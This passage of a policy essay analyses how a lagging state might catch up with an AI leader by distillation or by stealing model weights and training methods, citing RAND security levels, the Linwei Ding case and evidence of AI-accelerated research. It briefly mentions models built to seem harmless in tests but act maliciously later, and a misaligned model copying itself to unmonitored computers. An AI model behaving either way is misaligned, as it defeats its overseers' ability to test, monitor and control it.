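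It is harder to draw conclusions about China, the laggard. It has had direct or indirect access to the outputs of American models for most of the time it has been behind, and there is no sign that it was considering an attack and dropped the idea because it could distill instead. Both governments also wanted to preserve a trade truce, which they had extended to January 10, 2027. That alone would give them a reason to keep the dispute within commercial limits.

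Distillation may also make the leader less anxious, because the laggard has to send its questions to the leader's servers, where the leader can see what is being copied. Anthropic could watch MiniMax prepare a model before its release. The Free Press Journal reports that requests forwarded by Chinese companies also exposed one from a user whom Anthropic considered probably affiliated with the Chinese military. However, the laggard has a reason to look for a source that the leader cannot watch.

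It is unclear whether the dispute will stay commercial under the new restrictions. Chan expects the performance gap to widen in the near term, although a shift to Chinese chips could later make China's AI industry less vulnerable. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. CNA cites a precedent from 2025. The United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many advanced products require. Both governments then shelved their measures as part of the truce. A country that trails in AI but supplies something the leader needs can therefore use trade to fight for access to chips, without attacking the leader's AI program.

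## Theft of model weights and training methods

A state that stole a model's weights could run the model on its own chips, and the leader could not cut off its access or monitor its use. A state that stole training methods would not gain a new model immediately, but it could train a better one next time. The two kinds of theft require different resources, and the gains from them fade in different ways.

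### What stolen weights provide

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a model's weights are the product of everything that went into training it, including computing power, data and improved methods. A competitor would need all of these to reproduce the weights, while a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

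RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the GPT-4 training budget would pay for at least 15.6 trillion tokens of output, slightly more text than DeepSeek used to train V3.

Stolen weights would also make distillation easier, because the thief could see the full reasoning and token probabilities that companies hide from customers. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could use a stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones and so get around American chip controls. This would help a laggard with too few chips to run the full model widely.

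The weights contain much less information about how to build the next model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee expects a thief to learn the architecture and little else. He mentions one exception, a model that was trained on its developer's internal documents and might reveal their contents when asked. The thief could adapt the stolen model to new tasks, but would need the leader's newer methods and a great deal of training compute to turn it into the leader's next model.

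### What stolen methods provide

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), another RAND report, examines the theft of techniques and design know-how. It puts efficiency gains at roughly threefold a year, the lowest of the rates discussed earlier, which halves the compute needed for the same result about every eight months. At that rate, a laggard that stole methods eight months more advanced than its own would get twice as much from the same chips. Stealing methods two years more advanced would be equivalent to having eight times as many chips.

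Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected a much larger effect. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he argued that American companies had stopped publishing their advances and would be years ahead if they could keep them secret. He thought this lead could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a tenfold advantage takes more than two years of secret progress, and a hundredfold advantage more than four. Because Chinese models are only four to eight months behind on most measures, stolen efficiency gains would probably be worth much less than he predicted. But he also expected entirely new techniques, and a laggard without one might not be able to make up for it with any number of chips.

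To use stolen methods, the laggard needs training compute, suitable data, and engineers who understand the methods well enough to adapt them. It also has to recognize which of the stolen ideas work.

A stolen method stays useful longer than a stolen model because it can improve every model the laggard trains afterwards. The benefit lasts until the laggard would have discovered the method itself. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, so stealing OpenAI's method on the day o1-preview came out would have saved DeepSeek about four months at most. Stealing it earlier, while OpenAI was still developing the model, could have saved more.

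### How often a laggard would have to steal

Suppose the leader releases a new model every 4 months, and the laggard's own models match what the leader released 8 months earlier. The laggard steals a model's weights on the day of its release and needs one month to get it running. The 8-month lag is at the upper end of the recent estimates for China, and the other numbers are invented.

The laggard starts using the stolen model in month 1. The leader replaces that model with a newer one in month 4, and by month 8 the laggard's own researchers have produced something as good as the stolen model. The theft therefore gives the laggard seven months with a better model than it could have built itself, but that model is the leader's newest for only the first three.

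| What the laggard steals | Thefts in two years | How far behind it is | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release | 6 | 1 to 5 months | 3 months |
| Every second release | 3 | 1 to 8 months | 5 months |
| Every third release | 2 | 1 to 8 months | 6 months |
| Nothing | 0 | 8 months | 8 months |

One theft a year reduces the average lag by only a quarter. Keeping the lag to about three months requires a theft every four months, and a failed attempt leaves the laggard with an aging model. If each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of stealing three releases in a row is about 51 percent.

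Faster progress makes it harder to keep up through theft. If the leader released a model every 2 months, the laggard would need six thefts a year, and the chance that all six succeeded would be about 26 percent. Even if they did, the laggard would have the newest model running only half the time, because it would spend the other half getting each one to run.

The laggard would do better if it could steal models before their release. If the leader tests each finished model for three months before selling it, a laggard that stole the weights on the first day of testing and took a month to get the model running would have it two months before the leader's customers did. Stealing training methods would instead help the laggard's own models catch up, so it would keep some of the benefit even if the leader later blocked further theft.

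### RAND's five security levels

A laggard's ability to steal models this often depends on how well the leader's companies protect them. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including staff at AI companies and government security specialists, and defined five security levels (SLs) by which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of the protection required |
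|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security and login controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights that stay on guarded servers, with a log of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees | Strict limits on access, software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Critical protections built into hardware, and four independent layers |
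| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in use for customers, and eight independent layers |

Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 depends on how badly a state wants the model. RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year but reserve their best people and tools for a handful of targets. A state that thought a rival was close to a decisive AI system would presumably make that system one of those targets.

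RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Brass-Gershovich and his co-authors defined five similar levels for methods, which are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. The two highest levels could involve restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. A laggard that could not steal the model might then still learn how to build one. Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about protecting methods because he thinks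 only dozens of people at a company need to know the important details of any one advance.

### Where the leading companies stand

The leading companies' security is probably around SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay. If so, they can stop most criminals but not a determined and capable state. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, similarly estimated that most of these companies were finishing SL2 or reaching SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4.

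As described in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents suggest that both companies intend to go further. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. The company also limits how fast data can leave its network, but it does not yet meet SL4's requirement to enforce the limit in hardware. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for roughly the next year that are well beyond its current security. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for any model that has reached or is likely to reach its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never releases it. According to the essay, OpenAI is vague about what those safeguards would be and when it would apply them.

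Outsiders cannot easily check how secure an AI company is. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argues that a company could not prove its security even if it wanted to, so each company will suspect the others of cutting corners. It also argues that most of the benefits of security require SL5, the highest security level in RAND's 2024 report, which the companies are not really planning to reach. Work on SL5 is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues), the first version of a detailed standard, came out in May 2026, two years after RAND's report.

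In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April a group of unauthorized users reached its unreleased Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Neither incident involved a reported theft of weights, but both happened at a company that has warned more than most about Chinese copying.

### The Linwei Ding case

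The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved the equipment for training models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the original indictment alleged that he uploaded files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. At his trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages of this material.

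Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, while he still worked for Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a document he circulated in November 2023 referred to Google's computing platform and stated that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". US prosecutors charged him in March 2024.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria left the trade secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not presented enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according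 to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

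The case is therefore weak evidence of theft by the Chinese state. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had even meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files. Ding did apply to a government-backed program for overseas experts, but only in late 2023, after the period the judge considered. Before the August ruling, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wrote that Ding had collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers.

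It is also unclear how much the theft helped Chinese AI. A laggard short of advanced chips might benefit more from Google's chip designs than from one of its models, but only if it could manufacture the chips.

### Other known cases

A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that a Chinese group had been trying to get into the company since at least 2024. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral AI model in January 2024. Both leaks put weights on the internet, so they helped every follower equally.

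As of late 2026, no government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, though many people in the industry suspect it has happened. Mahmood cites a 2025 report in which insiders at American AI companies told interviewers they believed foreign states regularly stole frontier weights. Because such theft is secret, the insiders may not have had evidence for this belief.

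The lack of a confirmed theft is also weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The distillation campaigns are some indirect evidence that the accused companies did not have the weights of Anthropic's models, because they would have had little reason to send the models so many requests if they did. But a Chinese intelligence service could have stolen a model for its own use without sharing it with commercial developers.

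### Reasons for and against stealing weights

In a short, informal essay, Banerjee lists what a thief might gain from a stolen model, and he is skeptical of several items. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to the model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. It might sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but few governments would pay that much if a free open-weight model was only a couple of months behind.

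He sees more value in two other kinds of theft. A thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A thief could also steal a model that the developer had not yet released, which would be especially valuable if the model sped up AI research. In his example, only the leader has a model that makes research five times faster, so the laggard falls behind by another four months' worth of ordinary research every month. A laggard that stole the model and had enough chips to use it might stop the gap from growing.

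Theft also has drawbacks. Banerjee thinks a state would suffer diplomatically if the world learned that it had stolen an American frontier model. If the thief offered the model to the public, the developer could identify it, for example by checking for a secret response trained into the weights. A thief might get only one chance, because the victim would improve its security afterwards, although Banerjee would not be surprised if a capable attacker got many.

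For a laggard that already has good models, the value of stolen weights depends on how much better the stolen model is than those it can train or download. At present, stealing a released model would gain China only a few months. If the gap widened to two years, both theft and an attack would be worth far more. Theft is therefore most useful as a substitute for attacking when the motive to attack is strongest, provided the leader's security has not improved by then.

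### How theft compares with an attack

A government risks much less by stealing from an AI leader than by attacking it, and it can more easily deny a theft. China's government has so far faced few consequences for the Ding case. The court convicted one engineer, and the United States sanctioned five companies. China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A similar denial would not be believable after a missile strike on a data center.

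The earlier cost example shows how much risk a laggard might accept. In the version without lasting harm, attacking had an expected cost of 22 units and copying had a cost of 7. Theft is therefore better than attacking unless the risk of discovery adds more than 15 units to its expected cost. If a single theft has a 10 percent chance of discovery, attacking becomes more attractive only if the resulting crisis would cost more than 150 units.

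A laggard that relies on repeated theft to stay close to the leader is quite likely to be caught eventually. Stealing every release for two years takes six thefts, and if the leader has a 10 percent chance of discovering each one, the chance that it discovers at least one is about 47 percent. Theft would then be the worse choice if the resulting crisis caused a loss of more than about 32 units.

### How discovery could cause a crisis

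The discovery of a theft can cause friction between governments even when the stolen material is years old, as the Ding case shows. On October 19, 2026, more than three years after the last upload in the original indictment, the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The measures may include freezing their US assets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan and complained that it had received no warning. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" without specifying any.

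This was a commercial dispute over one engineer's files. The theft of a frontier model by an intelligence service would be more serious, partly because the leader could not tell whether the intruder had come only to copy the model. Some American analysts already treat theft and sabotage as a single threat. Mahmood describes a coordinated Chinese campaign to "steal and sabotage" American AI, although he presents direct sabotage of American training as a future possibility. An official who shared his view could see a spy's intrusion as the start of an attack.

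Discovering a theft could also delay the leader, much as sabotage would. The Cipher Brief mentions an experiment in which researchers built models that appeared harmless in tests but later behaved maliciously. A leader that found an intruder near its weights would have to consider whether it could still trust the model, and might stop using it or suspend training while it checked. If the check took two months, the laggard would have gained a model and slowed its rival by two months, even if it never intended sabotage.

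The leader might also wonder who had taken the weights. Banerjee includes the model itself among the possible thieves, since a system that did not share its developer's goals could copy itself to unmonitored computers. A government that could not rule this out would have another reason to treat the theft as an emergency.

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research. He argues that China could then immediately start its own rapid acceleration, which would eliminate the American lead and force both countries to race without adequate safety precautions. Such a theft would do the most to relieve a laggard's fear of domination. A leader would also be most tempted to respond to it with force, because closing accounts or improving security would not get the weights back.

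Stealing methods is probably less likely to provoke a crisis than stealing weights. A developer may be able to recognize its own weights, but it would have trouble proving that a rival stole an idea instead of discovering it independently. The laggard also wouldn't benefit until its next training run, which gives the leader less reason to respond immediately. Stealing methods may therefore be the safer way to catch up if the laggard thinks it has time, but only stolen weights would help soon enough if it expects the leader to finish a decisive system within a few months.

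## Whether a lag of months is short enough to remove the motive to attack

Chinese models are about four to eight months behind the best released American ones on most broad measures. Whether that should reassure Beijing depends on how long the United States would need to turn its lead into a lasting advantage. Nobody has measured this, so governments have to estimate it from how fast AI is improving and how quickly a country could put a better system to use.

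### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Researchers often measure AI progress by task length, meaning how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model can usually complete. If the leader's task length doubles every D months and the laggard is L months behind, the leader's model can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

**2^(L/D)**

If task length doubles every four months, a four-month lag leaves a follower behind by a factor of 2, and an eight-month lag by a factor of 4. If it doubles every month, those factors are 16 and 256. These doubling times are illustrative, not forecasts.

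How long a lag is safe therefore depends on the pace of progress. If a decisive advantage required a model that could handle tasks 16 times as long as its rival's could, the leader would need a 16-month lead at the slower pace but only a 4-month lead at the faster one.

The measured lag is also slow to reflect a change of pace, for example when a leader that is 8 months ahead starts to improve twice as fast while the laggard continues at the old pace.

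| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Measured lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 20 | 10 |
| 24 | 32 | 16 |

For the first 8 months, the laggard is still reaching levels that the leader passed before speeding up, so the lag stays at 8 months while the gap doubles. If the laggard then also doubled its pace, neither the lag nor the doubled gap would change.

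### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The leader could speed up in this way if its models began to do much of its research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, reported that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. At that point, the company had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

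Two months later, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, concluded that the pace had roughly doubled. It had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

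Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the unredacted evidence is weak, such as the interviews and informal polls in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If research were moving 12 times as fast, the benchmark scores would probably have risen much more than they did.

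Anthropic has since changed its own assessment. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. On November 10 the company stated in a regulatory filing that it had met this threshold (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

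A doubled pace does not necessarily keep doubling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would continue to accelerate without any additional researchers or computing power. Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing methods make new improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better methods produce more capable AI, which helps to find the next improvements. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Progress in methods keeps accelerating if:

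**direct effect of methods on new improvements + (effect of methods on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1**

With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8, so growth would gradually slow. If AI became twice as useful for research, the last value would rise to 1 and the total to 1.2, so growth would accelerate. Full automation of research would not guarantee accelerating growth, because the difficulty of finding ideas might increase faster than AI's ability to find them.

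Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to meet the condition. They roughly estimate the actual effect since coding agents arrived at 9 percent, though it has been rising. This does not contradict METR's measurement, which covers a period when Anthropic was still adding computing power.

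Even if each point of capability made research only 9 percent more productive, a lead could make the next one easier to win. SCSP put the best Chinese model about 9 points behind in November 2025. If each country's developers could use only their own models, the leader's research would be about 2.2 times (1.09⁹) as productive as the laggard's. The real difference is probably smaller, because Chinese developers have also used American models for programming.

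Progress may also slow. Cunningham and his co-authors list possible bottlenecks, including shortages of human judgment, good data, or computing power for experiments. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Models and methods the leader keeps to itself

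METR's figures cover three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. Zvi notes that the acceleration is hard to see in the scores of public models alone, and that including the internal ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier pace. A rival that relied on public scores could therefore underestimate the acceleration.

Anthropic finished training the first of the three models in July and had not released it by the time of METR's report in early November. Adding those three months or more to the published lag of four to eight months would put Chinese developers at least 7 to 11 months behind Anthropic's internal frontier, if they had no unreleased models of their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar figure on November 30, writing that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese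 models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A laggard must be able to query a model to distill it. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Restrictions on a released model can also prevent a laggard from distilling particular skills, as when Z.ai reportedly gave up on extracting Claude Fable's hacking skills.

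Anthropic has also made its methods harder to copy. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted METR's report partly because the details might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the weights better. In one month, a leading American company took steps against fast following, distillation and theft, although its stated reasons were safety and competition rather than the risk of a Chinese attack.

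The delay itself helps the laggard. Six weeks is a sizable part of a lead of six to 12 months, and Amodei called it "very substantial". Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period like this would limit how soon each model could help build the next, which would slow the compounding that makes a lag of months dangerous.

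Other companies still offer newer models to copy. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so a Chinese developer shut out by Anthropic could distill one of those instead. But if several American companies began to keep their best models for internal research, distillation would help the laggard match only the models the leader sold.

### Why an equal model does not give equal power

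A laggard with an identical model but fewer chips can run fewer copies of it. The estimate of computing power given earlier implies that the United States could run about 16 times as many copies as China if both devoted the same share of their chips to the model.

Sixteen times as many copies of an AI researcher would produce less than 16 times as much progress, because many would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments to finish. But even if output rose only with the square root of the number of copies, the leader would make four times as much progress as the laggard, so a laggard that had matched the leader's model would start to fall behind again.

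Cunningham and his co-authors suggest that a shortage of computing power to run models could slow research. Both countries could face this limit, but a laggard short of chips would reach it sooner. It would also have to choose between using the model for research, its armed forces and its economy, while the leader could do more of all three.

### How slowly economies and armed forces absorb AI

A lead in models or chips does not immediately make a country stronger. Rendall and colleagues describe the skeptics' argument that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have much effect. If an AI system designed a better missile, the leading country would still have to test it, build a factory for it and train soldiers to use it.

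The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) compiles evidence on how long it takes to adopt new technology and build the infrastructure for it. Smartphones took about four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption. Building a chip factory takes between 2.5 and 6.5 years, and building a data center takes between 1.25 and 5.5. If an AI lead has to pass through steps like these, turning it into a decisive advantage would take years, and a laggard only months behind could catch up well before the leader had finished.

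The leader's progress might also be narrower than its benchmark scores suggest. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish the skills needed to improve AI from the broader skills that most economic work requires. AI could become very good at optimizing its own training without becoming much better at running a factory or planning a campaign. METR's finding is also about tasks that are easy to measure.

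Cyberattack is an important exception, because software can run on computers a state already owns. A leader that used AI to find weaknesses in a rival's command systems might gain a military advantage within weeks. A nuclear-armed laggard may fear this much more than AI's effect on economic growth.

Slow absorption is also only partly reassuring, because the laggard has to absorb the technology too. If the leader starts reorganizing its industry a year earlier, the laggard may quickly match the leader's model but still be behind in using it.

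### RAND's conditions for a lasting lead

Sytsma's model distinguishes a temporary lead from one that grows. It tracks the gaps between two economic blocs in technology, AI deployment and hardware. Imitation by the follower helps close these gaps. But they can also widen, because wider deployment gives the leader experience that improves its technology, better technology encourages wider deployment, and a richer leader can buy more hardware.

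If hardware is plentiful, the condition for a lasting lead, in slightly simplified notation, is:

**βρ > ab**

Here a and b are the yearly rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close on their own. β measures how much deployment improves technology, and ρ measures how much improvements in technology increase deployment. Suppose both gaps would close at 20 percent a year, so ab is 0.04. If β is 0.25 and ρ is 0.2, their product is 0.05, which is larger than ab, so the lead grows. If copying made the technology gap close at 30 percent a year, ab would be 0.06 and the lead would fade.

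When a shortage of hardware limits deployment, the condition becomes:

**βμ > a(h − μ)**

Here h is the rate at which the hardware gap would close on its own, and μ measures how strongly extra income increases the leader's investment in hardware. If h is 0.2 and μ is 0.1, the first example again produces a growing lead (0.025 against 0.02), and faster copying again reverses it (0.025 against 0.03). A chip shortage can therefore protect the lead if the leader uses its extra income to buy hardware faster than its rival can.

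The most dangerous case is one in which better AI directly speeds up AI development. In Sytsma's model, this is enough to widen the technology gap. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic could be an early sign of this, although a national lead would widen only if Chinese developers did not speed up too.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The leader started with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded unless one of these feedbacks sustained it. The results below assume that investment responds quickly to higher productivity.

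| Length of the initial advantage | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100 times the follower's income in 20 years | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

Cutting the initial advantage from 24 months to 3 made extreme dominance less common, but it did not make the lead more likely to fade. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a lead lasts. A laggard that reduced its lag to three months would still have reason to worry if it could not weaken the feedbacks.

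These percentages are not real-world probabilities, because Sytsma drew each value evenly from a wide range. For the direct effect of AI on its own development, the range ran from −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap reinforced itself by assumption in about 62 percent of the simulations. It did so in 96 percent of those that ended in a 100-fold gap. If such self-reinforcement is unlikely in reality, extreme dominance would be much less common than in the simulations. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and reliably, and it leaves out alliances and most political responses.

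Even with self-reinforcing technology, the leader took about 10 years on average to reach a 100-fold income gap. That is far longer than a lag of months, but the follower may lose the chance to prevent the gap much earlier. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower restricts the leader's access to computing power and hardware once the leader's income is five times the follower's. A strong version of this policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Starting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent.

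A government that believed these results might act against the leader sooner, while it still could. But Sytsma models economic restrictions rather than attacks, and stresses that economic dominance is not the same as the ability to coerce. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

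### What Chinese leaders expect

The laggard acts on its own estimates of the lag and the conversion time. Public evidence suggests that China's government is not acting as if it expects a decisive AI lead. Rendall and his co-authors find that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and concludes that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance.

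This is indirect evidence about what China's leaders believe. Rendall and his co-authors rely here mainly on analysts and journalists writing in English rather than on Chinese government documents. One of the reports they cite describes growing talk of superintelligence in China. China's official support for distillation, as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, fits a government more interested in using AI widely than in reaching superintelligence first. But a government could pursue both aims and would have little reason to announce that it feared an American breakthrough.

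If Beijing does not expect a decisive lead, fast following, distillation and theft may be ordinary industrial policy rather than substitutes for war. Calm would then depend on Beijing's expectations, which could change quickly. Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also attribute an all-out race to expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win such a race.

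Neither side can measure the gap well. Rendall and his co-authors note that AI is much harder to count than missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. METR's tests of task length are also near their limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, and that METR could not measure much more than that without new tasks.

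In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and that a faster, more open race could reduce miscalculation. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous, and warns that a state might strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. METR's report provided partial openness, since any government could learn from it that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed, but Anthropic withheld most of the explanation. A Chinese official could therefore learn that the gap might be growing without learning how to close it.

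In the earlier cost example, a laggard 6 months behind had reason to attack if it saw a 7 percent chance of permanently losing 200 units. A government that thinks the conversion time is probably several years, but cannot rule out a few months, could easily see a chance that high. But uncertainty about which models the leader has, or where it keeps them, makes an attack less attractive because it is less likely to hit the right target. If an attack had a one-in-four chance of removing the lead instead of an even chance, the laggard would have reason to attack only if it saw a 17 percent chance of permanent loss.
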